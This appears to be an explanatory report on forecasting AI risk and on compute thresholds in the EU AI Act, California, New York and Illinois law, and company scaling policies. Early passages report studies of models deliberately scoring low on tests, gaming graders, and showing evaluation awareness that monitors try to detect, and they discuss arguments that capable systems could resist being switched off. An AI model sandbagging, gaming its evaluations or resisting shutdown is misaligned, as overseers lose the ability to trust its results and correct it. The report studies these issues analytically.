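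Growth in compute or capability does not guarantee that a model's reasoning will stay readable. A new design that passed lists of numbers between steps instead of words might reason just as well and leave no text to read. Readable reasoning therefore depends on the technique more clearly than any of the model's tendencies do. It is also a safeguard that a new technique could remove, so a forecaster who assumes that today's risks will carry over unchanged could be too optimistic.

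Other inspection methods also have weaknesses. Manek found that the best layer for detecting evaluation awareness was about 96 percent of the way through the network in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, but only 2 to 3 percent of the way through in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. A monitor designed around the best layer in the small models would have read the wrong part of the large ones, even though they belonged to the same family. Højmark and colleagues' method does not need readable reasoning, but it does need permission to retrain copies of the model.

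### What novices could do in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI's knowledge of biology helps beginners do practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models ran without the safety filters that would normally block some answers.

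The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did. That difference is well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. As in the arithmetic example, recording partial progress revealed a possible benefit that recording only success or failure did not.

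The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, about 12 percent of the AI group would have finished instead of 6.6 percent, and the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting that difference. The result makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and users, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

Biology experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted much higher completion rates, 27 percent for the AI group and 12 percent for the internet group. The AI models did very well on written biology tests, but in the laboratory they often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better for showing how to handle cells. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

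By contrast, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. Both findings can be right, because AI may help a lot with writing a plan but much less with carrying it out in the lab.

What people can do with AI thus depends partly on their training, their equipment and how the model presents its advice, all of which can change without any change in compute. Hong and colleagues caution that their result is not a worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer errors with sequences and users are getting more practice. But they provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

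In cybersecurity, an AI system can carry out an attack without a skilled human operator, so its skill should lead more directly to harm. But AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the attacker started with access to the network. AISI does not claim to know how the same models would perform against defended systems.

### The case for properties that survive a new technique

In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson argued in "More Is Different" that a change in quantity can produce new kinds of behaviour. Steinhardt (2022) applied this to AI in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, arguing that scaling alone would often give systems capabilities that nobody had designed. Fissile uranium is a physical example, because it explodes only when enough of it is in one piece to sustain a chain reaction.

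If AI changes in this way, observations of present systems will miss some properties of future ones. A week later, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt proposed thought experiments as another source of predictions. One can imagine a very capable system and work out what would help it succeed, even without knowing how it was built. Researchers can then check whether the predicted behaviour has begun to appear in present models.

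The best-known argument of this kind is that a system, whatever its goal, will usually do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more money or computing power. A sufficiently capable planner could therefore resist interference even if its designers never rewarded resistance. This reasoning does not depend on transformers or reinforcement learning, so a new technique would not by itself remove the danger.

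There is little evidence that present models pursue long-term misaligned goals. OpenAI found that when o3 deliberately scored low, some of this behaviour seemed partly motivated by the consequences for deployment or by limits on the model's abilities. But in 2025 Apollo Research found no models that proactively pursued such goals, and most covert behaviour was a reaction to the situation in the test. The incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured is another reason not to assume that a capable system will pursue one goal consistently.

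A narrower version of the argument has more support. If a developer selects for high scores, the scoring does not perfectly match what the developer wants, and the system can work out how it is scored, then reasoning about the grader will be rewarded whatever the system's design. For this reason, OpenAI suggests that large amounts of reinforcement learning might generally favour metagaming.

One of its experiments tested the role of incentives. Awareness of the test increased substantially during training when a high score would block deployment, but there was no such increase when a low score would block it. Anthropic has also seen signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a finding that Højmark and colleagues cite. The pattern is therefore not confined to one company, but both companies train large language models with reinforcement learning,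 so it has not yet been tested under a different technique.

Whether gaming the grader persists depends on whether the new technique still selects for scores that can be gamed. A method that learned without a grader would remove the pressure to game scores during training. The pressure would return if the developer built many such systems and released the one with the best test results.

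## Laws and company policies that use compute as a sign of danger

Regulators have to decide which AI models to examine before anyone has tested them for dangerous skills or tendencies. The European Union and three American states decide largely by training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. If a model's training compute exceeds a fixed compute threshold, its developer has extra duties.

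### What the laws require in 2026

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties on AI models for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold was unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, whose text is dated 27 July 2026. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception.

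The Commission can also add a model below the compute limit to the class, based on such things as its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles, according to the criteria reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. It can change the limit without a new law.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. An earlier draft would have let officials adjust the definitions by regulation, but lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the Legislature, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection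 Committee.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same limit. Lawmakers amended the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue figure. The original act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a large model's output to give it similar abilities, according to the National Law Review. The definition in the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) does not mention distillation.

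Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has the same compute limit and revenue test, but large developers must also pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. All three states apply the revenue test only to developers that exceed the compute limit. A company with $10 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 operations has no duties under these laws, while a start-up that trains a model above that limit has the lighter duties. The revenue test reduces compliance costs for small firms but doesn't measure how dangerous their models are.

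### The case for compute as a filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for these limits. It argues that compute should serve only as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer study, and that tests of what a model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs. Other laws use simple counts in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

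A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's skill at cyberattacks. For example, a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens will need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, assuming every token uses every parameter. The developer then knows that the model will exceed the American limits, and can secure its computers before there is a model to steal.

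Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they need thousands of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists detectability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain among the features that make compute practical to regulate. Heim and Koessler add that companies that rent out computers can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model. Outsiders without that access have to estimate. Epoch AI inferred compute from capability, the reverse of what regulators do, when it searched for undisclosed models above 10^25 FLOP. It looked for models that scored at least as well as weaker models known to have passed that level.

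Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude guide to risk. Compute correlates imperfectly with a model's loss, as does loss with capability and capability with risk. In a simple linear model where each correlation is 0.8 and compute affects risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Differences in compute would then explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. A correlation of that size may be enough to choose which models to test, but it is too weak to decide which ones a company may release.

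### When the technique changes

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed limit to stay useful. She writes that better data and training methods allow small models to outperform much larger ones. None of the policies she examined explained why its limit was 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other figure.

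One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, which Llama 3 8B easily beat with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so its training compute was about a fifth of Falcon's. The example still supports Hooker, though less strongly than the difference in parameters suggests. Both models were also far below either legal limit, so the example cannot show how well compute ranks the largest models.

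Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended the thresholds by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5 later broke that pattern, since it was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. Heim and Koessler had expected that if the relation between compute and risk weakened, it would do so gradually, but reasoning models changed it within months.

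Reasoning models also moved computation from training to use, and none of the legal limits count computation during use. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a model trained below a limit could become as powerful as one above it if its users let it compute for longer. But a model of GPT-4's level, given 100,000 times its usual computation, could probably not make good use of most of it, and making models able to use more takes further research. Adding computation during use to the legal total would be awkward, because the same model would be above the limit for one customer and below it for another.

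How to count reinforcement learning is a separate question, because it happens during training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute. That reasoning has become outdated as reinforcement learning has grown. The New York and Illinois laws explicitly include it, so a developer that uses 3 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 8 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has crossed their limits. If only pre-training counted, the same developer would be well below them.

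### Goodhart's law

Hooker also warns that developers will exploit vague rules for counting operations. She cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about British monetary policy. His point resembles Lucas's argument that a regularity can disappear once a government relies on it.

A developer could stop training just below the compute limit and make up the difference with better data, distillation or longer computation during use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several of these methods. Distillation is a particular problem for New York, because the original RAISE Act would have covered distilled models.

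Heim and Koessler reply that a developer using a given method cannot cut compute without also making its model less capable. This is true as long as the method stays the same, but a legal limit also gives developers a reason to look for methods that need less compute. The strength of that reason depends on what the law demands. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26-operation training run costs about $70 million. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is now $1 million, down from $10 million, and the duties are mainly publishing and reporting. Few companies would weaken an expensive model to avoid those duties, but many more would try to stay under the limit if crossing it meant a ban.

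### A fixed limit after four years

Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, close to the central estimates. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will then take, after four years,

10^25 / 3^4 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is barely above 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose at all (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing cost falls from $7 million to about $86,000. If chips also keep doubling their performance per dollar every 2.1 years, it falls to about $23,000. A model with the same abilities as one that once required notification, testing and incident reports would be far below the limit.

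The result depends heavily on the rate. Ho and colleagues' 95 percent range, from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, gives a requirement after four years of between about 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP. Efficiency may also improve more slowly for small training runs. At 1.5 times a year, roughly the most that Gundlach and colleagues' results imply, the requirement would fall only to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing fivefold a year, so a regulator who wants to examine only the leading models has to raise the compute limit. A regulator who wants to keep examining models with a given capability has to lower it instead.

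| Years from now | Limit that tracks a fixed capability (FLOP) | Limit that tracks the largest models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^27 |

After four years the two limits differ by a factor of about 50,000. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is not obvious whether a limit should be raised or lowered. The EU Act instructs the Commission to amend its limit when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising it. But one of the reasons the Act gives for amending it is algorithmic improvement, which is the main reason to lower it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the aim is to capture the most advanced models at a given time. The Commission adds that society may adapt to more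 capable models, which would justify raising the limit as defences improve.

### How many models will exceed the limits

A fixed limit will cover more and more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected growth in spending, chip performance and the number of models, then drew simulated models from the resulting distribution. It lists xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, as the first model known to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Its median forecast was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 forecast ranges from 61 under pessimistic assumptions about investment to 528 under optimistic ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower limit by the end of 2028.

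Epoch AI counted only notable models, and it counted a model and the versions later developed from it as one. A regulator that examined each version separately would have more work than these figures suggest. But only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The count may therefore be below the median forecast, though this is hard to confirm because so many developers keep their compute secret.

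Hooker proposes a limit that moves automatically to cover the same top percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. In the median case of Epoch AI's forecast, only 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, so a moving limit could save a lot of work. But it would also release models from scrutiny simply because larger ones had appeared. If a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous in 2027, an equally capable one will still be dangerous in 2030 unless defences have improved.

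### Company policies based on effective compute

Some AI companies tested at intervals of compute growth instead of setting a fixed limit. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase. Both also called for tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning.

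These triggers rise as compute grows. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's forecast found, a fourfold increase takes about seven months and a sixfold increase about nine. No one needs to know in advance what level of compute is dangerous, as long as tests are frequent enough to detect the danger before a model goes far past that level.

But effective compute is much harder to measure than raw compute. If it grows 15-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes six months, and if it grows 50-fold, it takes a little over four months. The three-month rule partly made up for this uncertainty.

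Both companies later relied less on the multiples. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the fourfold figure as one sign that a model was notably more capable, and added six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements as another. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, centres on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Google DeepMind's later versions replaced the sixfold rule with regular testing, with more frequent tests if progress speeds up.

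### Sorting models or forecasting danger

A compute limit that only triggers an examination can be useful even if it misclassifies many models. Suppose 200 models exceed the limit and 10 of them are dangerous, while two dangerous models fall below it. Regulators who examine all 200 can find the 10. If the same limit were a ban, it would stop 190 harmless models and still miss the two dangerous ones below it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accordingly argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends using compute limits for duties such as registration, where including a harmless model mainly creates unnecessary paperwork.

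Some proposals would rely on compute much more heavily. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would use a compute limit to decide when developers must pause, arguing that tests cannot detect every possible risk. This is a reasonable objection to relying on tests, but it does not show where the limit should be. Anyone who sets a pause limit is forecasting that the danger begins near that amount of compute, so the proposal depends on all four steps of a hazard forecast being correct. The paper also recommends that regulators be able to revise the limit quickly as algorithms improve.

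The existing laws mostly use compute to sort models, and none of them treats compute as the danger itself. New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident. These laws leave the third step, finding the danger level, to large developers, who must decide which capability levels could pose such a risk and then assess their models against them.

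Using a compute limit as a filter still means predicting that models below it will not need examining. The EU can correct a mistake because the Commission can designate a smaller model, but the three states' definitions have no such exception. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings, recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53*, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in September 2029 could match one that would have needed 8 × 10^27 when the governor signed SB 53. Under the current limits, none of the three state laws would require its developer to test it.
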